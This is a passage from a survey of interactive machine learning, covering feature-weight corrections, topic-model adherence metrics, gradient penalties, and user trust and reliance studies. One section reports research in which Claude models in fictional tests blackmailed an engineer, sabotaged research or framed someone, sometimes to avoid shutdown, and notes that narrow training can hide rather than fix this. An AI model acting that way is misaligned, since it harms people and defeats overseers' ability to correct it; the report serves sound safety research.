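$$\frac{5+3}{54+100}=\frac{8}{154}\approx 0.052$$

This is about 1.95 times as high, so if nothing else differed, the odds that a message containing "canadian" once is about baseball would nearly double.

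As a side effect, the correction lowers the probability of every other word in the baseball folder by about 2.6%, because the denominator has grown from 150 to 154. For a message with ten occurrences of other listed words and no "canadian", these reductions multiply and cut the odds of baseball by about 23%. Some borderline messages could switch to hockey because of a change to a word they don't contain.

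A correction made through a fixed prior would also lose influence as the user labeled more messages. Suppose she files more baseball messages until "canadian" has appeared 30 times among 1,000 words. Its frequency is still 3%, but raising its prior from 1 to 5 now increases the probability by only about 12%, from 31/1,050 to 35/1,054.

EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling the priors. It keeps the ratio of the word's prior to its count constant, and does the same for the two sums. The original ratios were 5 to 3 and 54 to 100, so the new prior is 50 and the priors sum to 540:

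$$\frac{50+30}{540+1000}=\frac{80}{1540}=\frac{8}{154}$$

The probability is exactly what it was after the user dragged the bar. Her correction now acts as a fixed multiplier on the word's observed frequency. If the correction was a mistake, more training messages won't weaken its effect, and she has to reverse it herself. The rule also can't apply as written to a word that has never appeared in the folder, because its count is zero and there is no ratio to preserve.

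### Better corrections or more labels

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full prototype, and 37 used a version without explanations or word weights, in which they could only move messages into folders. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

People with the full prototype added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times, but labelled only 47 messages, compared with 182 in the labelling-only group. The researchers compared the resulting classifiers by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of messages put in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier finds). The full prototype's users reached an average of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the labelling-only group. Each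 of their actions also improved the score about twice as much as an action by the labelling-only group.

However, the labelling-only group's classifier could use only ten words at a time, which the program chose again after each new label. Most text classifiers use nearly every word. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier offline with all the words in the labelled messages, the labelling-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had almost four times as many labels, which now helped more than the other group's corrections to individual words.

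After the same number of actions, however, the labelling-only group never did better than the other group, even with all the words included. Word-level corrections therefore seem most useful when labels are scarce or slow to produce, or when the user needs a new folder before she has many examples for it. If each label takes a second and there are plenty of messages, labelling may be the better use of half an hour. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the word tools also distracted people from labelling. Three users of the full prototype labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

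The researchers also tested how well people understood the classifier by giving them a few training messages about swimming and tennis and asking them to explain how it would sort 12 new ones. People who had used the full prototype scored an average of 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the other group. Most of the difference was in how well they understood the effect of words with no obvious connection to a topic, which affect predictions only because they occur in the training messages. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well, even though the full prototype showed it in a bar chart. The groups' average scores on this were 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

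The 52% figure probably overstates how much people had learned. During the test, only the full prototype's users had a list of important words like the one in the program, and that list would have made the less obvious words easier to spot. Across both groups, people with higher scores tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

### A measure of adherence

In EluciDebug, a user can see where she left a bar. In more complex models, an update may make only part of the change a user requested, so researchers need to measure how much of the change was made. Much of this work uses topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents. A topic is a ranked list of words, such as "court, law, justice, rights, legal", together with the documents that use them most. Users can add or remove words, change their order, and merge or split topics.

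Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, propose a control metric that compares the change a user gets with the change she asked for. For a word's position in a topic, it is

$$\text{control}=\frac{\text{actual change in rank}}{\text{expected change in rank}}$$

A score of 1 means the model did exactly what the user asked, 0 means the word did not move, and a negative score means it moved the wrong way. If the user moves a word up two places and the update puts it one place lower than it started, the score is −0.5. For a new topic, the measure is the share of the user's chosen words that appear in it.

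Kumar and colleagues compared three systems. Two of them use priors in much the same way as EluciDebug, adding imaginary occurrences of a word to a topic, but differ in how they calculate the updated topics. The third uses constraints, which push the real occurrences of the word towards the topic. In one test, a simulated user added "injustice" to the legal topic, where it ranked 1,035th. A system with priors moved it to first place. The system with constraints moved it only to 631st, because the word was too rare to rise any higher even if all its occurrences went to that topic. If the user expected first place, the control scores are 1 and

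$$\frac{1035-631}{1035-1}=\frac{404}{1034}\approx 0.39$$

Kumar and colleagues ran the systems on 7,000 news articles with two kinds of simulated user. "Good" users tried to make a mixed topic more focused, and "random" users made arbitrary changes. When good users created a topic from chosen words, the system with constraints scored 0.81. When random users created one from unrelated words, the same system scored 0.08, because the articles contained no such topic. The systems with priors scored 0.98 or more in both cases, because they created topics even from unrelated words.

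High adherence is therefore not always desirable. The constraints produced more coherent topics overall, with more closely related top words. When a user asks for a nonsensical topic, a warning may be more helpful than carrying out the request, and Kumar and colleagues think future systems need a way to tell users when a request doesn't fit the data. A low control score alone doesn't show whether the system prevented a mistake or failed to carry out a sensible request.

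### What users noticed

Simulated users can't get annoyed when a system is slow or doesn't apply their corrections as intended, so Smith-Renner and colleagues tested the same three approaches on people. They recruited 100 freelancers online and excluded five from the analysis for often misreporting which tools they had used. Each participant received about 9,000 tweets complaining about airlines, already sorted into ten topics, and spent 20 to 45 minutes improving the topics for an imaginary travel blog.

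The researchers measured adherence with the control metric. They measured instability as the share of the top 20 words that changed in topics the user hadn't touched. The systems differed on both measures, and on speed:

| System | Adherence | Instability | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, faster version | 0.84 | 0.12 | 15.2 |
| Priors, more stable version | 0.82 | 0.03 | 20.4 |
| Constraints | 0.70 | 0.12 | 19.3 |

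An instability of 0.12 means each correction replaced two or three of the 20 words in an average untouched topic, while 0.03 means each correction replaced fewer than one.

Asked what they disliked, 42 of the 95 participants mentioned slow updates and 21 mentioned a lack of control. Participants made an average of 31 changes, so at these speeds the updates took eight to ten minutes of a session lasting a little over half an hour. All three systems were slow, and the tutorial had been faster, which raised expectations. Complaints might rank differently for a system that updates in a second.

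Of these properties, only adherence had ratings that differed significantly between systems. Participants rated the system with constraints 4.6 out of 7 for making the changes they asked for, against 5.5 and 5.7 for the other two. They noticed failures most when the result was easy to check, such as when a word should have moved up a list. One participant tried the same reordering three times without success. People using the system with constraints also spent the least time on the task, and Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that some may have given up because their input seemed to have no effect.

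Two participants listed instability among the things they disliked, two listed it among the things they liked, and many didn't notice it. One participant liked how a word list rearranged after an addition because this brought up related words. Another removed a word from one topic and was unhappy to find it in a later one. Users may welcome unexpected changes while exploring unfamiliar documents but find them a nuisance once a topic is the way they want it. The researchers recommend letting users lock the parts of a model they are satisfied with.

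Participants' judgement of the result also differed from the automatic measure. Nearly all (98%) thought they had improved the topics, but the coherence score rose for only 42%. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that the score weights every topic equally and is based only on top words, whereas a person may care about a few topics and the documents in them. A model could therefore become more useful to its user while its score falls. But people may also overrate a model because they worked on it, and this study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

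### Training a model to stop using a feature

Neural networks have no word list whose bars a user can drag. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people correct a network by marking the parts of an input that it should ignore. They add a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's output is sensitive to those parts:

$$L=E+\lambda_1 R+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad R=\sum_{\text{marked }(n,d)}\left(\frac{\partial S_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2$$

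$E$ is the usual measure of error, which is small when the network gives the right answers. $R$ penalizes the network for relying on features that the user has marked as irrelevant, and its sum covers only those features. In this sum, $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$, and $S_n$ is the sum of the log probabilities that the network gives to each class for that example. The derivative measures how much $S_n$ would change if the feature changed slightly. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small, which is common practice.

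To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures (brightness 180 for a 3, 80 for a 7) but was random in the test pictures. A network trained in the usual way got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary digits.

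The user doesn't have to mark every example. In a simpler collection of coloured images, a network could succeed by using either the corners or the top row, but it always learned to use the corners. Marking the corners in about 5% of the training images made it switch to the top row. Fifty marked images, or 0.2%, were enough if every training step included some of them.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose. Developers normally choose such settings by checking accuracy on examples held back from training, but those examples may contain the same misleading squares, in which case a network that ignored the squares would score lower. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the two main terms are about equal in size. If $\lambda_1$ is much too large, the network stops learning the task and guesses at random.

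The method also requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, each penalized for relying on the features that the earlier ones used most, and let an expert choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy.

Penalizing a model for responding to small changes in an irrelevant input can miss reliance that appears only after large changes. For example, an alarm might output the higher of two smoke detectors' readings. On a training example with readings of 1 and 0.9, a slight change in the second reading doesn't affect the output. If the user marks the second detector as irrelevant for that example, the penalty is already zero and training has nothing to correct. But if the first reading later drops to 0, the output will be 0.9, entirely because of the detector the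 user wanted the alarm to ignore. Marking examples in which the second reading is higher would expose the problem, so the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

Marks on an image can also be too crude to express what the user means. Teso and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights a red sports car. The network may be responding to the colour, the type of car or the presence of any car, and marking the pixels as irrelevant would penalise all three. Some newer systems therefore let people correct named concepts instead of pixels. These systems are useful only if the network's concepts match the user's.

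Later methods penalise other kinds of explanation or reward the network for using features that people consider relevant. A comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, summarised by Teso and colleagues, found that none was best on every measure. All of them depend on the explanation being faithful. If an explanation wrongly attributes a prediction to the snow in a picture of a husky, the user's correction targets the snow and leaves the network's real fault in place.

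### Whether corrections of language models carry over

A developer who corrects a large language model's response usually wants to change more than that response. If the model tries to deceive someone in one test, she wants it to stop deceiving people in untested situations too. A correction that works only on the original case has high adherence by the measures above but solves very little.

One approach is steering, in which researchers raise or lower an internal feature of the model while it is running. It is easy to reverse, because the model returns to its previous behaviour as soon as they stop. But changing a feature that responds to a topic may have little effect on what the model does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to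 treat the work in that collection as preliminary. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, which suggests that adjusting a single neuron will often be too weak a correction.

Further training changes the model itself, and there is better evidence about how far the effects of this training reach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied serious misbehavior by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in fictional tests. Depending on the test, the models could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and they sometimes did so to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

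The researchers first tried the obvious correction: they generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but also gave its reasons. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens.

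Training on another set of examples achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens, although these examples looked much less like the tests. In them, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on such assessments.

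Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right generalises better than demonstrating it. Their experiments support this, but the quality of the examples mattered too. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no correction. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice itself or both.

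Training on documents also improved behaviour in the tests, although few of the documents resembled the test scenarios. The researchers used texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, and a large enough collection reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. That experiment used training environments aimed at preventing harm, however, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the correction would survive training that rewarded bad behaviour.

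A narrow correction can stop a model from failing a test without fixing the broader problem the test was meant to detect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have looked about equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues therefore judge a correction by tests that differ from the training examples. These tests still cover a limited number of situations. Most of the experiments also used two older models, so they don't show how well the same methods work on more capable ones.

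## Trust and frustration: how explanations and feedback affect users

A user may remain suspicious of a system that carries out her correction, or be happy with one that ignores all her feedback, so researchers who test explanations on people often ask about trust. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance.

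Trust is a disputed criterion because an explanation can raise it without making the system any better. Doctors who trusted the pneumonia model more would have sent more asthma patients home. Too little trust also does harm. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites a case in which train operators distrusted their automated alarms and switched them off, and accidents increased.

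Many authors therefore ask for appropriate reliance instead, which means that users follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may trust a system simply because it agrees with her, or may have to rely on a system she doesn't trust.

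### Ratings, and what people do with advice

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that a system performed reliably, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. They combined the three answers into one trust score, although the last statement is closer to transparency than to trust. Researchers can't tell from a score of 5 alone whether people trust a system too much or too little, because the scale doesn't measure how well the system actually performs. Some researchers also ask people to estimate the system's accuracy, which can be compared with its actual accuracy.

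To measure reliance, researchers usually ask a person for an answer, show her the system's answer, and record whether she changes her own. Suppose she sorts 100 hockey and baseball messages with help from a classifier that gets 80 of them right. Her first answer is right for 60 of those 80 and for 10 of the other 20, so she would score 70 without help.

The simplest measure counts how often her final answer matches right advice and how often it differs from wrong advice. If she ignores the classifier completely, she still matches 60 of its 80 right answers, so by this measure she appears to follow good advice 75% of the time. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review of explanations in decision-making, objects to such counts because they can't separate good judgement from answers that merely overlap with the advice.

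Two newer scores leave out the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

If she ignores the classifier, she scores 0/20 = 0 on AI reliance and 10/10 = 1 on self-reliance. If she always follows it, she scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and gets 80 messages right. If she accepts its correction in 15 of the 20 cases and rejects its mistake in 8 of the 10, she scores 0.75 and 0.8. She then gets 60 + 15 + 8 = 83 messages right, more than she or the classifier would get right alone.

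Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used the simple counts, ten used the relative scores, and two used a third scheme. Someone who corrects a wrong answer because of good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance" under the third scheme, but appropriate reliance under the other two.

### Explanations for a weak and a strong classifier

Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that explanations would make people want to fix a model, and would frustrate them if they couldn't. They ran the same experiment twice with the hockey and baseball classifier, recruiting 180 online workers each time. In the first run, the classifier was trained on 16 labelled emails and was 76.5% accurate; in the second, it was trained on 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

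Participants imagined they were deciding whether to use the classifier on their boss's inbox. Each reviewed 20 emails with predicted labels. Five of the labels were wrong in the first experiment and two in the second. The researchers divided participants evenly among six conditions. Participants either saw the three highlighted words or did not, and they either gave no feedback, confirmed or corrected each label, or supplied three useful words for each email. Everyone also told the researchers the right label for each email, so even the people who gave the model no feedback had to think about whether its label was right.

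The model never used this feedback. Participants believed it would do so after the twentieth email, but the researchers collected their ratings without showing them new predictions. This let the researchers separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better model.

With the weak classifier, people who saw explanations were more frustrated, trusted the model less and were less willing to use it. People who gave either kind of feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more than those who gave none, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination. But the researchers found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are especially frustrating for people who can't respond to them.

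The written comments suggest that people were mainly frustrated by how bad the model was. The paper reports that 81% of participants with explanations thought the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those without. It also gives an overall figure of 40%, which doesn't fit the other two, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The highlighted words often looked wrong to participants. When they chose their own words, 77% of their choices were not among the model's top three.

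This result could count in favour of the explanations if the goal is appropriate reliance rather than more trust. A classifier that gets a quarter of its emails wrong may deserve less trust, and the explanations showed people some of its real weaknesses. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured how people felt about the model, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

With the strong classifier, average frustration fell from 3.9 to 2.6 out of 7, and neither explanations nor feedback changed it significantly. Average trust rose from 4.1 to 5.1, and this time explanations and feedback interacted in their effect on it. People who had to supply words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it.

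### Expecting a model to improve by itself

Smith-Renner and colleagues also expected explanations to make people think a model would improve, because it would seem able to reflect on its mistakes. Explanations had no such effect in either experiment. Supplying words as feedback did raise expectations of improvement, compared with giving no feedback.

However, many people expected improvement even when they had given the model nothing to learn from. In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants an email that the classifier had got wrong and asked what it would predict now. These are the shares who thought it would get the email right:

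| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, only 13% explained that the model had nothing to learn from. Another 28% thought it would learn from its own mistakes. One participant in the second experiment wrote that "the machine gains consciousness". In real systems, a user who thinks a fault will correct itself has little reason to report it.

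After the experiments, the researchers applied everyone's feedback to the classifiers to measure its effect on accuracy. The weak classifier's accuracy rose to 83.6% on average with corrected labels and to 86.2% with supplied words. The strong one gained about one percentage point. Seeing explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 points, so explanations affected how people felt about the model much more than how useful their feedback was.

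### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues found that feedback had the opposite effect on trust. In their study, 153 online workers reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30, with boxes around what a program had supposedly identified as human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand, placing some around other objects and leaving some faces unmarked.

Half the participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. The other half also deleted bad boxes and drew missing ones. They believed the system was learning from these corrections, and waited 45 seconds between rounds for a fake update. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

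Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections. Participants noticed whether it was improving. But those who had corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of its accuracy and lower trust ratings than those who had not, whether the system had improved or got worse. The effects were small, with feedback accounting for roughly 4–5% of the variation. The researchers think fixing errors made the errors easier to remember.

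The experiment couldn't test that explanation properly because the two groups differed in several ways. The people who drew boxes also believed that the system was updating, and had to wait for it. Honeycutt and colleagues separated some of these differences in a 2026 paper. In its first experiment, with 107 people and the system's accuracy held at 80%, they independently varied the kind of feedback and whether people believed the system was updating, reusing two groups from the earlier study.

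Believing in the updates made no significant difference to any measure. People who drew boxes perceived a greater decline in the system than people who only marked results as right or wrong, which fits the idea that fixing errors makes them memorable. But feedback had no significant effect in this experiment on trust or on the accuracy estimates people gave after each round. The paper's abstract says that feedback lowered trust, but the evidence for this comes from the 2020 study.

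### Choosing words instead of drawing boxes

Honeycutt and colleagues also tested whether people would react differently when the feedback was more subjective. People can reasonably disagree about which words best indicate a text's topic, whereas the location of a face has a right answer. They repeated the design with a classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and showed the five words that had contributed most to each answer. To give people something to correct, they reversed what the model had learned about "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that it treated these words as signs of history.

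One group gave no feedback. Another corrected labels and rated the relevance of the five words. The third also chose and ranked better words. The system stayed 80% accurate and again used none of the feedback. Among 144 online workers, the three groups didn't differ significantly in trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant they found the words. The researchers then rotated the order of the passages, repeated the experiment with 94 computing students and got the same result.

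Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words feels like teaching the system to think as the user does, while drawing boxes feels like correcting its mistakes. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single task, and that the text system explained its answers while the face detector didn't. Neither the text experiments nor the new face-detection experiment found a significant effect on trust. With groups of 30 to 50 people, the experiments could easily have missed a loss of trust as small as the one found in 2020.

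### Why feedback raised trust in one study and lowered it in another

System quality probably doesn't explain why the results for the weak email classifier and the 2020 face detector conflict. Participants saw similar accuracy from both, with the classifier getting 75% of its emails right and the face detector 80% of its photographs.

A likelier reason is that people correcting the face detector did extra work only when it was wrong, while people giving feedback to the email classifier responded to every email, including those it had sorted correctly. If effort makes errors memorable, it should do so more when only errors require effort.

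The timing of the ratings may also matter. Participants in the email experiments rated the model just as they expected it to start using their feedback, so their trust may partly reflect hope that it would improve. Participants in the face-detection experiment rated what they had seen after two supposed updates. Kulesza and colleagues' EluciDebug updated immediately, which would let users judge the effect of their corrections directly, but its main experiment didn't separate the effect of giving feedback from that of getting a better model.

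Feedback lowered perceived accuracy in both the email and the face-detection studies, although their trust ratings differed. In the email study, people who supplied words to the weak classifier rated it lower at telling hockey from baseball than people who gave no feedback, even though they trusted it more. Honeycutt and colleagues treat estimates of accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, but here the two moved in opposite directions. The wording of the question could therefore determine whether a study finds that feedback raises or lowers trust.

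### Which explanations help health workers improve a model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) let people change a real model and measured whether it improved. The participants had cared for diabetes patients as nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants or trainees. The model predicted diabetes with 80% accuracy from 768 women's health records, which contained extreme values and suspiciously many zeros.

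In the first study, 70 people had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by changing its training data. They could drop a feature, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or accept automatic repairs. Each person used one of three dashboards. The first explained the data, with charts of each feature, warnings about odd values and an overall quality score. The second explained the model, with its most important features and main decision rules. The third combined both.

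People with the combined dashboard improved the model most, and 89% of them raised its accuracy. They also reported a heavier workload. The paper gives success rates of 59% for the data dashboard and 40% for the model dashboard, but the group sizes fit these percentages only if they are swapped. The accuracy scores of those two groups didn't differ significantly. In all three groups, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic repairs.

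The three groups gave similar trust ratings and scored about the same on a test of how well they understood the system. Measuring only trust and understanding would not have revealed the advantage of the combined dashboard.

Interviews with 30 other health workers help explain the result. Sixteen said explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. One pointed out that nurses already know glucose matters for diabetes. Nineteen said openness about problems in the data was important for understanding or trust. Most of those who had only the model dashboard were wary of changing the data by hand because a bad change could lead to poor predictions. Some participants suggested that colleagues should approve changes first.

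The combined dashboard's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Participants could try many changes and keep whichever scored highest on the test data, which risks the overfitting that Dudley and Kristensson warn about. The researchers also excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the tasks or the questions. The combined group was the smallest, with 18 people, possibly because more of its members found the dashboard overwhelming and didn't finish. Every group also had some explanations, so the study can't show how people would have done with none.

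### Explanations in conversation

Conversation might be a better way to explain a model, because users can ask for what they want to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard of five explanation methods, including SHAP and a tool for trying out changes to the application. Two more groups used the same methods through a chatbot with fixed menus, and for one of these groups the chatbot also highlighted the features that each user had relied on in their first answer. The last group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which selected from the methods and put the results into words.

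| Interface | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot using the person's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, those who saw only its advice kept their answer 57% of the time on average. Those with the GPT-4 chatbot kept it 11% of the time, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. Every group with explanations gave up right answers significantly more often than the group without them, though individual scores are crude because each person received at most three pieces of wrong advice. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. All five would have done better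 on average by copying the AI, as would the people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study.

He and colleagues say in their abstract that the conversational interface gave users a better understanding than the dashboard, but their test found no significant difference. The GPT-4 group was worst at naming the features that influenced the model's predictions, although the researchers scored answers against SHAP's ranking, and such rankings can be unreliable. The researchers think that rich, interactive explanations give people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent text strengthens it.

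*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that found a smaller and more favourable effect. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The improvement came from people accepting correct advice more often, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The benefit would shrink if the AI were right less often.

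People may need to learn whether an assistant's advice was right before they can adjust how much they trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they were told the right answer after each question. When they weren't told, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was by the end. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. Earlier studies found that people could judge the quality of advice without being told the answers, but the paper suggests that an assistant arguing in ordinary language can make implausible answers more convincing.

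Other features of an AI's answer can change how much people rely on it, sometimes for the worse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Making people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance but takes more effort.

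### What short experiments can show about the criteria

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brief tasks with little at stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The simulated face detector didn't change in response to users' corrections, so the researchers could be sure that any difference between groups didn't come from a better model. But this also means the experiments can't show how people feel about a system after their corrections have improved it.

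The email experiments show that people want to be able to correct a model. Participants rated this at 6.4 out of 7 for the weak classifier and 6.3 for the strong one, whether or not they had seen explanations. This supports responsiveness as a criterion, but the participants were responding about an imaginary boss's inbox and may not bother to give feedback on their own. The experiments also required feedback from those assigned to give it, whereas most real systems make it optional.

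A 20-minute session is also too short to show how trust develops. After a year with the same email program, someone may stop noticing explanations that annoyed her on the first day. Doctors and loan officers know more about their work than most participants in these experiments knew about their tasks, so they may recognise wrong predictions more easily.

Most of these experiments also cannot show which properties an explanation needs, because they compare having an explanation with not having one, or one format with another. The words highlighted by the weak email classifier accurately showed what the model relied on, and they lowered trust. False highlights that picked out sensible words such as "goalie" and "pitcher" might have raised it. To find out whether faithfulness matters to users, a researcher could give some people accurate explanations of a model and others plausible but inaccurate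 ones, then compare how often each group overrides the model's mistakes. Raees and Papangelis describe a step in this direction by Morrison and colleagues, who extended the relative reliance scores to cases where the advice is right but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

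## Where the proposed criteria overlap and conflict

A system designer has to decide which criteria to meet and which to give up. Researchers have published several lists of criteria that could help, but wrote them for different purposes, so the lists cover different things and the same word can mean something different on each.

### Who made the lists, and why

Lipton surveyed the literature to see what people meant by "interpretable" and sorted the findings into two groups. The first covers what people hope to gain: trust, causal insight, models that still work in new conditions, useful information, and fair and ethical decisions. The second covers properties that might provide these, namely transparency and post-hoc explanations. Lipton noticed that people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about. A hiring program, for example, should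 choose productive employees legally and ethically, but developers usually can't train a model directly on legality or ethics.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) also treat interpretability as a way to check for properties that are hard to measure, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and trust. They then list factors that might determine which explanation suits a task, including how much time the user has and how many units of information the explanation contains. They call these factors hypotheses and propose testing them by filling in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and looking for patterns. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. The table would take a lot of work, since every cell would need an experiment in a real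 application. The other lists come mostly from existing papers, which takes less work but doesn't ensure that the criteria matter in practice.

The longest list is in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), which collects 36 items from a survey of the literature under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. The items range from the types of data a method accepts to how much an explanation reveals about the training data. Sokol and Flach want every explanation method to come with a completed sheet, and they filled one in for LIME. They avoided the word "standard", partly because they thought enforcing one could slow research.

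Nauta and colleagues needed categories for sorting the evaluation methods they found in 361 papers. They gathered properties from conceptual writing about explanations, merged those that differed only in name, and tried to keep the overlap small. The result was twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co":

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation shows why the model didn't give a different answer) and covariate complexity (whether it uses concepts that people understand).
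- Presentation: compactness, composition (its format and organisation) and confidence (whether it includes probabilities).
- User: context (whether it suits the user's needs), coherence (whether it agrees with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can influence it).

Sankaran offers data scientists five principles that connect interpretability with ideas they already know from statistics and design. The principles are parsimony, simulatability, sensitivity to small changes in the data or model, movement between local and global explanations, and the "gulfs" that slow down a program's users.

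*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) was written for people who design products. According to Microsoft's own account of the work, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the researchers collected more than 150 recommendations from research papers, blog posts and internal documents, grouped them by theme, and revised them over several rounds with design experts. The 18 guidelines that remained cover a user's first encounter with a system, normal use, errors, and changes over time. The researchers dropped "build trust" because they wanted each guideline to be specific enough to observe in the interface.

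Kulesza and colleagues based their seven principles of explanatory debugging largely on earlier experiments with users. The table shows these principles beside the closest terms from the other six lists, though terms in the same row may differ in meaning.

| Criterion | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Sankaran | Amershi and colleagues | Kulesza and colleagues |
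|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | – | Data and model transparency | – | Simulatability | – | – |
| Faithfulness | – | – | Soundness | Correctness | – | – | Be sound |
| Completeness | – | – | Completeness | Completeness | – | – | Be complete |
| Small size | – | Number of cognitive chunks | Parsimony | Compactness | Parsimony | – | Don't overwhelm |
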